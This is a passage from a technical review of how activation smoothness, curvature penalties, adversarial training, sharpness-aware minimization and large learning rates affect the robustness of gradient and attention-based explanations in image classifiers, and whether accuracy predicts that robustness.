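The drop in robustness at β = 7 could be chance, caused by one unlucky training run, or robustness could really dip at intermediate values of β. A Softplus unit whose input is 0.22 from the bend has a second derivative of 0.25 at β = 1, 1.02 at β = 7 and 0.24 at β = 20. The second derivative for that unit is largest at almost exactly β = 7, because the bend is gentler at smaller β and too narrow to reach the input at larger β. In general, a unit at distance d from the bend has its largest second derivative at β = 1.54/d.

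The attack might exaggerate such a hump. At very large β, the network may be just as easy to manipulate, but the second derivatives give the attack less useful information. Under either version of this explanation, the rise should extend over neighbouring values of β, because units sit at many different distances from the bend. A sharp rise at β = 7 alone would suggest chance.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

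The direct evidence comes from one research group, which used the two activation methods as baselines in a paper arguing for a different approach. The group therefore had little reason to find the best β for the swap. It trained all the networks from scratch on small datasets with ten classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues name the full ImageNet and already trained transformers as the next step. Testing trained transformers matters most for the swap, because its main attraction is that it works on finished networks.

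The best-supported result is that retraining with Softplus makes a convolutional network's explanations more stable. It appears in all three ResNets and agrees with the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues. The evidence that the swap alone stabilizes explanations more than retraining does is much weaker. It comes from one network with chance-level accuracy, two of unknown accuracy, and a transformer in which the difference is 0.01.

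A better experiment would start from one trained ReLU ResNet-50 and change one thing at a time:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A. Swap only | The smoother activation |
| B. Swap, with batch normalization's stored statistics recomputed | Removes much of the offset without changing any weight |
| C. Retrained, with batch normalization's learned factors fixed at the ReLU network's values | Lets the other weights adapt |
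| D. Retrained freely | Lets the learned factors grow and undo some of the smoothing |

If accuracy recovers from A to B while R stays low, the swap itself was smoothing the explanations, and retraining is largely unnecessary. If R rises along with accuracy, the collapse caused most of the apparent robustness. A higher R in D than in C would mean that training uses the learned factors to sharpen the bends again.

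The experiment would need several training runs at each of about six values of β, including 5, 7 and 10, and should report accuracy with every value of R. It should also repeat the attack with more steps and several random starting points. If the rise at β = 7 shifts to other values of β in different runs, it is due to chance. If it recurs at β = 7 under the ordinary attack but disappears under the longer one, it is a product of the ordinary attack.

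## Can training make explanations robust without changing the activation?

A network can keep its ReLUs and still learn a function that bends less. Most methods for this add a penalty to the training loss. Others compute the loss on altered images or weights, and one changes only the learning rate.

### Penalties on the weights and the Hessian

Weight decay is the simplest penalty. It adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in experiments on CIFAR-10 that it can make a ReLU network's heat maps much more stable under noise. But it is indirect, because it shrinks all weights, whether or not they add to the network's curvature near real pictures.

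A Hessian penalty targets the bending at the training pictures themselves by adding λ‖H(x)‖ to the loss. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed it in 2020 alongside the smoother activation. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels the Hessian has about 23 billion entries, so training has to rely on an estimate. The version that Chen and colleagues tested compares the gradients at two neighbouring points:

Hv ≈ (∇f(x + κv) − ∇f(x)) / κ

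Here κ is a tiny number and v is a direction of length 1 whose entries have the same signs as the gradient. This measures bending in only one direction, but an attacker is likely to use that direction because the effects of many small input changes add up along it.

Penalizing curvature has no effect on the logits of a ReLU network, because their Hessian is zero inside every linear region. Researchers therefore either penalize the curvature that softmax gives the probabilities or the loss, or replace ReLU with Softplus before applying the penalty. With Softplus, the results reflect both the penalty and the change of activation.

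### A small Hessian can be misleading

Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten also divides every logit, its gradient and its Hessian by ten. The predicted labels and the pattern of every logit's heat map stay the same. The Hessian penalty falls by 90%, but the explanation is as easy to overturn as before. Joo, Jeong and colleagues make this argument in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023). The classification loss discourages this shrinking, because smaller logits mean less confident predictions, but training can still greatly reduce the penalty by making predictions slightly less confident.

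They illustrate the problem with a small two-class network, trained with an extra term that rewards uncertain predictions. The gradients at two neighbouring points pointed in very different directions, and were close in raw distance only because both were short.

The remedy is to penalize the change in direction as well. For each training picture, Joo and colleagues draw a random perturbation δ, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit at x and at x + δ, and minimise

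L + λ₁ · ½(1 − cos α) + λ₂ · ‖∇z_y(x + δ) − ∇z_y(x)‖

where L is the usual classification loss and α is the angle between the two gradients. The angle term equals a quarter of the squared distance between the two rescaled maps, so it targets what the sensitivity R measures, though for random perturbations and not the worst case. It can't safely be used alone. With a large λ₁, training sometimes produced heat maps that highlighted edges whatever the picture showed, which makes them very stable and not worth looking at.

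The two gradients are taken a finite distance apart, so the penalty is also affected by any kinks between them. It therefore works on ReLU networks, although all the networks in the study, including those trained without the penalty, used Softplus with β = 3. For ResNet-18, the table shows the average cosine similarity between the plain-gradient maps before and after adding random noise of up to 16 intensity steps. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

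| Added to training | CIFAR-10 cosine (accuracy) | ImageNet-100 cosine (accuracy) | Training time, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 (94.0%) | 0.79 (79.0%) | 1 |
| Hessian penalty | 0.86 (93.3%) | 0.83 (78.9%) | 9.0 and 13.9 |
| Distance term only | 0.91 (93.3%) | 0.91 (78.0%) | not reported |
| Distance and angle terms | 0.93 (93.0%) | 0.94 (78.0%) | 4.1 and 4.9 |

A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44°, and 0.93 to about 21°, so these penalties add a good deal of robustness beyond what a smooth activation provides. Most of the gain comes from the plain distance term. The angle term, which is the new idea, adds only 0.02 to 0.03 to the cosine.

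The evaluation also favors both alignment terms over the Hessian penalty, because its noise has the same uniform distribution as the noise in training. Accuracy fell by up to one point partly because Joo and colleagues chose the settings with the most stable maps among those that lowered accuracy by no more than one point.

### Keeping the top features on top

People who read a heat map mostly look at its few brightest spots. Chen and colleagues therefore designed R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness) to keep the k most important features ranked above all the others. The gap h_ij is the score of a top-k feature i minus the score of a feature j outside the top k. An attack succeeds if it closes any of these gaps, so a defense can make them wider or make them close more slowly.

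By "thickness" they mean the average gap along the straight line from the original input to the perturbed one. To first order, a perturbation of length at most ε leaves an average gap of at least

h_ij − (ε/2) ‖H_i − H_j‖

where H_i is the row of the Hessian that describes how feature i's score changes. If the gap is 0.3, the norm is 0.4 and ε is 1, the average gap is at least 0.1. That doesn't rule out a flip, because the gap at the far end of the line could already be −0.1.

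R2ET puts both parts of the bound into the loss:

L − λ₁ Σ h_ij + λ₂ ‖H(x)‖

The sum runs over all pairs of a top feature and another feature. Chen and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for every pair, whereas a real attacker has to use a single perturbation for all pairs. The practical advantage of the loss is that training doesn't have to search for perturbations.

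In the ranking attack described earlier, where Softplus did well on tabular data and poorly elsewhere, the percentages of top features that survived were:

| Dataset | ReLU | Estimated Hessian penalty | Adversarial training | R2ET, gap term only | Full R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
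| MNIST | 59.0 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP | 69.4 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

Unlike Softplus, the Hessian penalty did slight harm on all three tabular datasets but gained 26 points on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. These results are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that methods which only smooth the curvature usually do badly. The Hessian penalty beat full R2ET on CIFAR-10 and came within half a point of it on MNIST. It was the best method on BP, though it made the predictions somewhat worse.

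Even with the Hessian norm computed exactly, which is possible on small tabular datasets, the penalty did worse than plain ReLU on Bank (81.9) and COMPAS (77.2). A poor estimate of the Hessian therefore doesn't explain these results. A more likely reason is the shrinking that Joo and colleagues describe. If training lowers the Hessian norm by shortening the gradient, the gaps between features shrink in proportion, and the ranking is no more robust. This would also explain why adding the Hessian term to the gap term lowered R2ET's score on Bank by nearly 20 points.

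R2ET leaves the architecture unchanged, so in principle its training can start from the weights of an already trained ReLU network. Someone who has such a network might prefer R2ET to replacing ReLU with Softplus, which changes the function those weights compute.

### Training on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training was invented to protect labels. At each step it looks for a small perturbation δ that increases the classification loss as much as possible, and then trains on the perturbed picture. If each input value may change by at most ε, a first-order expansion gives

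max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|

For small perturbations, then, adversarial training works like a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Nothing in it refers to the explanation.

Chen and colleagues adapted adversarial training by choosing the perturbation that most disrupts the feature ranking, while still training only on the label at the perturbed input. To save time, they searched for each perturbation in a single step. The result was worse than ordinary training on four of the seven datasets, which they attribute to the known instability of single-step searches. The training objective may matter as much, because a network can label x + δ correctly without keeping the same explanation there.

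Input Gradient Alignment, a 2020 method, does involve the explanation in training. It searches for damaging perturbations and trains the gradient to align with the input image. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Joo and colleagues found that it raised the cosine similarity of explanations under noise from 0.76 to 0.84, while training with their own two terms raised it to 0.90. Input Gradient Alignment made training a ResNet-18 about 26 times slower.

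ATEX, by Tang and colleagues, avoids derivatives of gradients. It trains a network to make stable predictions around each picture, using an already trained network as the teacher, and puts no constraint on the explanation. On the same small network, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.0%, but the cosine rose only from 0.760 to 0.771. A likely reason is that a constraint on predictions misses the tiny ripples described earlier, which an attacker can exploit. ATEX is at least fairly fast, taking 2.2 times as long as ordinary training.

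Moshe and colleagues (2024) penalize how far a network's neuron activations move when the input changes. This is a sensible target in a ReLU network, because the logit gradient changes only when some unit switches on or off, and a unit that moves less will switch less often. The penalty does not prevent all switching, however, since a unit close to zero can switch even when the movement is small.

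### Penalizing the gradient, or flattening the loss around the weights

The "explicit curvature regularization" of Mehrpanah and colleagues adds

λ ‖∇_x l_y‖²

to the loss, where l_y is the log-probability of the correct class. Despite the name, this is a penalty on slope. It affects curvature because part of the Hessian of a log-probability consists of products of first derivatives, so smaller slopes make that part smaller. To train on the penalty, the computer has to differentiate the input gradient again with respect to the weights, which made training about four times slower.

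Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for the worst nearby weights instead of the worst nearby picture:

min over Θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(Θ + δ)

where Θ stands for all the weights. Each training step first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and then applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low over a whole neighbourhood of weights. It needs two forward and two backward passes per step instead of one of each. Whether flatness with respect to the weights brings flatness with respect to the input is a separate matter, and the case for a large learning rate depends on it too.

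### The case for a large learning rate

Suppose the loss depends on one weight θ as ½aθ², where a is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces θ with (1 − ηa)θ. If a is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last one did. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η.

Mehrpanah and colleagues start from a theorem by Wu and Su (2023) that extends this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step uses a random batch of examples. Near a stable minimum, the sum of the curvatures over all weight directions is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This limit is 400 at η = 0.005 and 4 at η = 0.5. A large learning rate therefore rules out sharp minima without an added penalty, which is why they call the method implicit curvature regularization.

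The next step goes from weights to inputs. The first layer uses its weights W and the input x only through the product Wx. Let g be the derivative of a logit z with respect to that product. The derivative with respect to the weights then has size ‖g‖‖x‖, and the derivative with respect to the input has size at most ‖W‖‖g‖. It follows that

(‖x‖²/‖W‖²) ‖∇_x z‖² ≤ ‖∇_W z‖²

so a network that is insensitive to its weights can't be very sensitive to its input. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, with that layer's input h_(l−1) in place of x. Adding up the layers gives the ratio

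c(x) = Σ_l ‖h_(l−1)‖² / (‖W_l‖² ‖∇_x h_(l−1)‖²)

Combined with the ceiling on the weights' curvature, this limits the input curvature to about 2/(η c(x)).

The argument needs three assumptions:

- Training has nearly converged and is stable. Early training doesn't qualify, although in a three-layer network trained on MNIST the sensitivity already fell with the learning rate well before convergence.
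- The loss has second derivatives with respect to both the weights and the input. A ReLU network violates this at its kinks.
- The ratio c(x) doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked this in the same small network, where the ratio did rise, mainly late in training.

They also warn that the relationship may not hold with adaptive optimizers. Adam, for example, gives every weight its own step size, so no single η sets the ceiling. This seriously limits the result in practice, because most transformers are trained with adaptive optimizers.

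Even with all three assumptions, the proof shows only that a larger learning rate η lowers the upper bound on input curvature. As with Softplus, the curvature itself may not fall. The proof assumes that curvature is closer to its bound at high learning rates, but this works against the conclusion, because the low-rate network's curvature can then be further below its own bound.

The theory also limits a different quantity from the one R measures. Mehrpanah and colleagues drop the part of the Hessian that contains the logits' second derivatives, because it vanishes as the predicted class's probability approaches 1. But the part they keep vanishes just as fast, and with two classes it affects only the length of the heat map, which R does not measure. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect short gradients than stable explanations, and the evidence for the method comes from the measurements.

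### Sensitivity and cost in the 2026 study

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 at a learning rate of 0.5, compared with 0.005 for the base network and all the other methods. Using one high rate for every layer made vision transformers unstable. The researchers traced the instability to the final classification layer, which receives unusually large signals in these networks. For ViT-B/16, they used a rate of 0.01 for that layer and 0.1 for the rest, compared with 0.001 in the base network.

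The table gives R for the plain gradient under attack.

| Dataset and network | Base | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | SAM | Large learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
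| STL-10, ResNet-34 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| STL-10, ViT-Tiny | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

On Imagenette, the large learning rate gave the same R as retraining with a smoother activation, 0.10 and 0.07. It takes no more compute per training step than the base network, and the rate is the only added setting to tune. None of the Imagenette networks in the table fell more than one percentage point below the base network's accuracy, so their stability isn't due to a collapse in accuracy like the swapped ResNet-50's.

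Results were worse on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and SAM both made the ResNet-18's explanations easier to manipulate, and SAM did the same for the small transformer on STL-10. The gradient penalty may have failed because it made the gradient smaller without stabilizing its direction, and the direction of a small gradient is easier to change. Adversarial training was the only penalty that lowered R in every row.

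The large learning rate also lowered R for the plain gradient in every row, but it did not lower R for every attribution method. On STL-10 it raised the small transformer's R from 0.39 to 0.47 for integrated gradients and from 0.38 to 0.53 for Grad-CAM. The change in rate was small there, from 0.05 for the base network to 0.1 for the high-rate one, with 0.01 for its last layer. Mehrpanah and colleagues again blame the small dataset.

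Some of the comparisons are uneven. The adversarial training for ResNet-50 used an ε of 0.0001. Even if that limit applies to each pixel value separately, the whole perturbation has a length of at most 0.04, while the evaluation allows attacks with a length of up to 1. Perturbations that small barely change the loss, so adding the losses on the original and altered pictures, as the paper's formula does, gives roughly twice the original loss. With plain SGD, this has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Part of adversarial training's benefit may therefore come from a higher effective learning rate.

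The base network is also a weak baseline. Practitioners commonly start training ResNets with this optimizer at a learning rate of around 0.1, which is 20 times 0.005 but only a fifth of 0.5. An ordinary ResNet may therefore already have much of the robustness that the study attributes to a large rate. Nobody has combined the large rate with the penalties, partly because several of the other methods diverged at higher rates.

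The gains are also smaller under random perturbations, as they were for Softplus. The base ResNet-50 had an R of 0.23 in this test, compared with 0.19 for adversarial training and 0.15 each for the gradient penalty, SAM and the large learning rate. SAM looks much better in this test than under attack.

### Where curvature control stops working

Vision transformers offer another kind of heat map, which doesn't use the gradient. For each patch of the picture, an attention layer computes a score for every patch, and softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weights determine how much information the patch receives from each one. A "raw attention" map shows these weights directly, while attention rollout combines the weights of all the layers to trace the information back to the input.

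The entropy of such a map measures how evenly its weights are spread across the patches. It is highest when every patch gets the same weight and zero when one patch gets everything. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the lower the minimum entropy a layer can reach, the more its attention map can change. With two patches and no lower limit on entropy, the weights can go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy has to stay above 0.5, the most extreme maps are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are 0.85 apart.

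A layer with a higher minimum has fewer maps available, so the two furthest apart can't be further apart than before. This proof limits only the largest possible change, not the change an attacker achieves on a given picture.

A large learning rate works against robustness. It tends to enlarge the weights that produce the attention scores, and larger scores let softmax concentrate on fewer patches. This lowers the minimum entropy, so the attention map can change more.

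Mehrpanah and colleagues tested whether the normalization is responsible by replacing softmax with an unnormalized version. This version applies GELU to the quantities used to compute the scores, multiplies the results, and doesn't make the weights add up to one. The table gives R for the ViT-B/16 on Imagenette.

| Training | Softmax, raw | Softmax, rollout | Unnormalized, raw | Unnormalized, rollout |
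|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| GELU built in before training | 0.13 | 0.11 | – | – |
| GELU swapped in afterwards | 0.12 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Gradient penalty | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| SAM | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Large learning rate | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

With softmax, a smoother activation has little effect, whether it is introduced before or after training. The large learning rate leaves the raw map unchanged but nearly triples R for rollout. The gradient penalty makes both maps less stable. Adversarial training helps a little. It also makes attention almost perfectly even, which fits the entropy account but means the heat map shows little.

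Without the normalization, the large learning rate lowers R for both maps, but the unnormalized network starts with a much higher R. Even after the improvement, its raw map has an R of 0.33, more than twice that of the ordinary softmax network with no protection. For a map that multiplies attention by gradients, the large rate raised R from 0.73 to 1.01.

The test also leaves the cause uncertain, because the improvement occurred only with GELU. When Mehrpanah and colleagues used ReLU, Softplus or two other functions in its place, less even attention again went with higher sensitivity, as with softmax. They conclude that removing the normalization is necessary but not sufficient. Their own CIFAR-10 results contradict the claim that it is necessary. In a small transformer with ordinary softmax attention, the large learning rate cut the raw map's R from 0.91 to 0.00, and SAM and the gradient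 penalty had almost the same effect. Entropy evidently affects whether an attention map is stable, but other factors must too.

Unnormalized attention also has a practical drawback, because a network that uses it can't reuse the weights of existing transformers and must be trained from scratch. Mehrpanah and colleagues present unnormalized attention as a way to test their explanation, not as a finished remedy.

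## Do networks that perform better have more robust explanations?

Accuracy has so far been a poor predictor of attribution robustness. Some changes to training improve both, while others improve one and worsen the other. A network with 83% accuracy can have the same average sensitivity R as one with 75%.

Someone who says that better networks have more robust explanations could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

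| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Better performance causes robustness | An experiment that raises accuracy and holds fixed everything else that affects curvature |
| Performance and robustness go together across training methods | Accuracy and R for many separately trained networks |
| A network can have both | One network that does well on both, next to a properly tuned baseline |

### Accuracy and sensitivity across training methods

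Mehrpanah and colleagues made the widest comparison, measuring accuracy and R for seven versions each of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Imagenette. The table gives R for the plain gradient under attack.

| Version | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 R | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
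| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Base (ReLU) | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation, retrained | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation, swapped | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

A network can perform better and also have more robust explanations. The gradient penalty and the large learning rate each made the ResNet-50 at least 6 points more accurate than the base network and cut R to about a sixth of the base network's value. But the base network's low learning rate makes it a weak baseline, and better tuning alone might have produced some of the same gain in accuracy.

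The table shows little evidence that more accurate networks have more robust explanations. On both architectures, retraining with a smoother activation produced the same R as training with the large learning rate, but accuracy was 8 points lower on ResNet-50 and 10 points lower on ViT-B/16.

A rank correlation puts a number on this. It orders the networks by accuracy and by robustness (lowest R first) and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. The published averages give these values, with tied networks sharing a rank:

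| Test | ResNet-50, all seven | ResNet-50 without the swap | ViT-B/16, all seven | ViT-B/16 without the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | −0.29 | 0.14 | −0.33 | 0.09 |
| Random perturbations | −0.16 | 0.44 | −0.22 | 0.09 |

Leaving out the swapped network changes the sign of the relationship between performance and robustness every time. Leaving it out is justified for ResNet-50, where it performs at chance, but not for ViT-B/16, where it still classifies 59% of photos correctly.

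None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. If accuracy and robustness were unrelated, seven networks would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.29 more than half the time. To be significant at the 5% level, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction with seven networks and 0.89 with six. The networks also aren't independent, since the swapped version has the base network's weights.

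The networks' order by accuracy is also fragile. If the base ResNet-50 had scored 80% instead of 77%, which is within its reported spread, the correlation of 0.14 would become −0.03. All seven accuracies differ significantly in Mehrpanah and colleagues' tests, but another training run could reorder networks that are 1 or 2 points apart.

Their choice of settings also makes it harder to see a relationship between performance and the robustness of explanations. They prioritized validation accuracy when tuning each method, so most of the table shows each method near its highest accuracy. Six of the seven ResNet-50 accuracies fall within 9 points of one another.

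### The sign depends on what changes

The CIFAR-10 networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained in 2020 are a larger sample. Across the fifteen combinations of activation and weight decay in the earlier table, the more accurate networks tended to have heat maps that were less stable under noise (the rank correlation between accuracy and stability is −0.61).

That figure combines two opposite effects. In the ReLU network, moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 at the same weight decay made the heat maps more stable but reduced accuracy.

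The correlation between networks' accuracy and the robustness of their explanations depends on which settings researchers vary. It is positive when they vary only weight decay, up to a moderate level, and negative when they vary only β, so there is no reason to expect one value to hold in general.

### When the learning rate changes both

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that raising the learning rate of their ResNet-50 shortened the gradients and lowered R, without necessarily changing validation accuracy. Accuracy did rise by 6 points between the two rates in their main comparison, but they warn that rates close to the point where training breaks down can slightly reduce it, and suggest stopping training earlier to limit the drop. So the gain in robustness doesn't seem to depend on a gain in accuracy.

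The result was different for a small vision transformer with unnormalized attention on CIFAR-10. As the learning rate increased, accuracy rose and the last layer's raw attention map became more robust. R, computed for this map instead of a gradient, fell from 0.52 at a learning rate of 0.02 to 0.25 at 0.07 (the final layer had a tenth of these rates). But R for a map that multiplies attention by gradients rose from 1.14 to 1.22 between the same two rates, so not every explanation became more robust.

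A shared cause can produce this pattern even if accuracy has no effect on robustness. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the learning rate adds 3 points to accuracy and takes 0.2 off R:

| Learning rate | Accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 77% | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.2 |

Accuracy predicts robustness perfectly in these invented figures. But if someone kept the learning rate at 0.005 and reached 83% accuracy by collecting more training photos, R would still be 0.6. A test of whether accuracy itself matters has to change accuracy without changing the learning rate, as adding photos does.

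A better argument links robustness to generalization, meaning how well a network's performance on its training data carries over to new data. The theory behind the large learning rate concerns the network's behaviour on the training photos, but R describes its behaviour on new ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore expect smaller robustness gains when a network generalizes poorly.

Their STL-10 results fit this. With so few labelled photos, the transformers with unnormalized attention generalized worse, and R on test photos was hard to control even where the large rate had reduced curvature on the training set. Good generalization may therefore be necessary for robustness to carry over to new photos, but it may not create that robustness.

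### Changing performance on purpose

Few studies test the causal claim directly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) point out in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that most earlier work tried to improve explanations by changing the attribution algorithm, which left open how training affects explanation quality.

Kiourti and colleagues came fairly close to such a test. For each of three datasets, they trained one network properly and another with the same settings for only one or two passes through the data. Their accuracies were 99.1% and 69% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays.

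Kiourti and colleagues then ranked attribution methods by a standard sensitivity measure, and the order changed with the amount of training. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients came last on the well-trained network but fourth on the badly trained one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation came third on the well-trained network and last on the badly trained one. When they compared only inputs with similar logits, the order stayed the same.

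Ranking the methods within a network by robustness doesn't show which network has the more robust explanations. The standard measure doesn't show this either, because it doesn't rescale the heat maps, so a barely trained network could score well just because its gradients are small. Extra training also changes the weights and therefore the curvature, so even a clear difference in R between the two networks would not prove that accuracy caused it.

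Research on text classifiers shows that two improvements can easily look like cause and effect. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained sentiment classifiers with a penalty for attributions that disagreed with the words human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. They measured agreement with the annotators rather than robustness, but the logic of their test also applies to robustness.

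When the penalty was applied to the top layer's attention weights, the agreement score of those weights rose from 35.6 to 78.6. The F1 score (a measure of classification performance) on an unfamiliar set of film reviews also rose, from 91.0 to 93.1. One possible explanation for the better performance is that the classifier relied on more sensible words.

But agreement changed much less for other attribution methods applied to the same classifier, from 59.0 to 64.5 for one and from 58.5 to 58.4 for another. Training had mostly changed the top layer's attention, and the classifier still relied on much the same words.

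Ferreira and colleagues then forced close agreement using attention combined across all layers. This time the other methods' scores changed too, and the one that had reached 64.5 rose to 87.9, but the F1 score fell to 89.6. These figures are averages over 15 training runs. Greater reliance on the marked words evidently didn't cause the original improvement. An equivalent test for robustness would lower R by several methods and check whether accuracy changed with it each time.

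In medical imaging, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) also reports only a tenuous relationship between good heat maps and generalization. On synthetic images with a misleading clue outside the relevant region, training the network's heat maps to avoid the clue improved both the maps and generalization. In real data, many networks that generalized well had poor maps, and vice versa. The samples were small, and the test data differed greatly from the training data. A map counts as "good" here if it overlaps the right part of the image, but such a map can still be easy to manipulate.

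### Accuracy doesn't determine the gradient

A network's test performance depends on its outputs at the test inputs, while its gradient depends on how the output changes around them. Two networks can give the same output for every test input and still have different gradients there.

In genomics, biologists train networks to predict how active a stretch of the genome will be from its DNA sequence, and use attributions to find the letters responsible. In a review of this work, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) warn that gradient attributions can be unstable even when a network predicts well on new sequences. One reason they give is benign overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in its training data without losing accuracy on other data. Fitting this noise leaves small ripples in the learned function that an attacker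 can exploit.

They also note that gradients contain spurious components because DNA is discrete. The usual encoding represents each position with four numbers, one for each letter, of which one is 1 and the others are 0. The four numbers always add up to 1 in a real sequence. Take any network f and add a term that vanishes for real sequences:

f′(x) = f(x) + k(x) · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

Here k can be any smooth function of the whole sequence. The two networks make identical predictions for every possible sequence, so they perform equally well on any test. But at a real sequence, the two networks' gradients differ by k(x) in all four entries for that position.

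Suppose f has the gradient (0.8, −0.2, −0.3, −0.3) at this position for two sequences that differ by one letter somewhere else. If k is 2 for one sequence and −2 for the other, the gradients of f′ are (2.8, 1.8, 1.7, 1.7) and (−1.2, −2.2, −2.3, −2.3). The angle between them is 154°, so R for this pair would be 1.95 for f′, close to its maximum, and 0 for f.

Subtracting the average of the four entries from each of them recovers the original gradient in both cases. Nagai and colleagues recommend corrections of this kind. The example is artificial, but it shows that an accurate network can have unstable gradients.

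According to the review, the filters in a network's first layer learn recognisable DNA patterns reliably only under strong architectural constraints, such as highly non-linear activations. This doesn't contradict the results on Softplus, because it concerns how readable the filters are, not how far an attack can move an attribution. But choosing β to make the activation smooth enough for stable heat maps could make the filters harder to read.

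### Confidence can change the measurement

A network usually becomes more confident as it learns to classify better, and greater confidence alone can raise R when the attribution is the gradient of a log-probability. Such a gradient can change direction when the less likely classes exchange probabilities, as in the earlier example of a three-class linear network.

That network's logits were z₁ = −x₁ − x₂, z₂ = −x₂ and z₃ = −x₁. To make it more confident, multiply all three by a constant s greater than 1. Every predicted label stays the same, and so does the direction of every logit's gradient. But the gradient of −l₁ now points along

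(σ(s(x₁ − x₂)), σ(−s(x₁ − x₂)))

These are the slopes from the two-unit Softplus example, with s in place of β. A larger logit scale sharpens softmax just as a larger β sharpens Softplus. Between the inputs (−4.75, −5.25) and (−5.25, −4.75), R is 0.48 at s = 1 and 1.40 at s = 10. The network's accuracy is the same at both scales.

Comparing accuracy with R could therefore make more accurate networks look less robust only because they are more confident. Mehrpanah and colleagues also expect curvature to rise as accuracy saturates, but in their CIFAR-10 sweep the large learning rate outweighed this effect.

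The rule of stopping at a fixed training loss should reduce differences in confidence, because networks with the same loss tend to be about equally confident on the training photos. But it doesn't guarantee equal confidence on new photos or cover the swapped networks. To check whether confidence affects R, one could divide each network's logits by a constant chosen so that all the networks have the same average confidence, then measure R again. This leaves accuracy unchanged, so any difference in R that disappears was due to confidence.

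### Stable explanations from a network at chance

A single poorly performing network can also distort the comparison. The swapped ResNet-50 had chance-level accuracy and very stable explanations, and including it in the rank correlations made higher accuracy appear to reduce robustness.

Inaccurate networks can also have unstable explanations, though. A ReLU network with random weights also performs at chance on average, but its explanations can still change at the kinks. Chance-level accuracy therefore doesn't predict whether R will be high or low, and it makes sense to set a minimum accuracy before comparing networks.

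Even among networks above that minimum, misclassified photos could distort the comparison. A less accurate network misclassifies more of the test set, and if misclassified photos tend to lie close to the border between two classes, their explanations may be easier to change. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only correctly classified photos. Reporting R separately for correct and incorrect predictions would show how much of the difference between two networks comes from the mix of photos, and would need no new training or attacks.

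## Is a more stable explanation also a more faithful one?

An explanation method that highlights the middle of every picture has a sensitivity R of 0, but a doctor can't learn from it why the network classified one scan as malignant and another as benign. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes such a constant explanation as the extreme result of minimising sensitivity alone.

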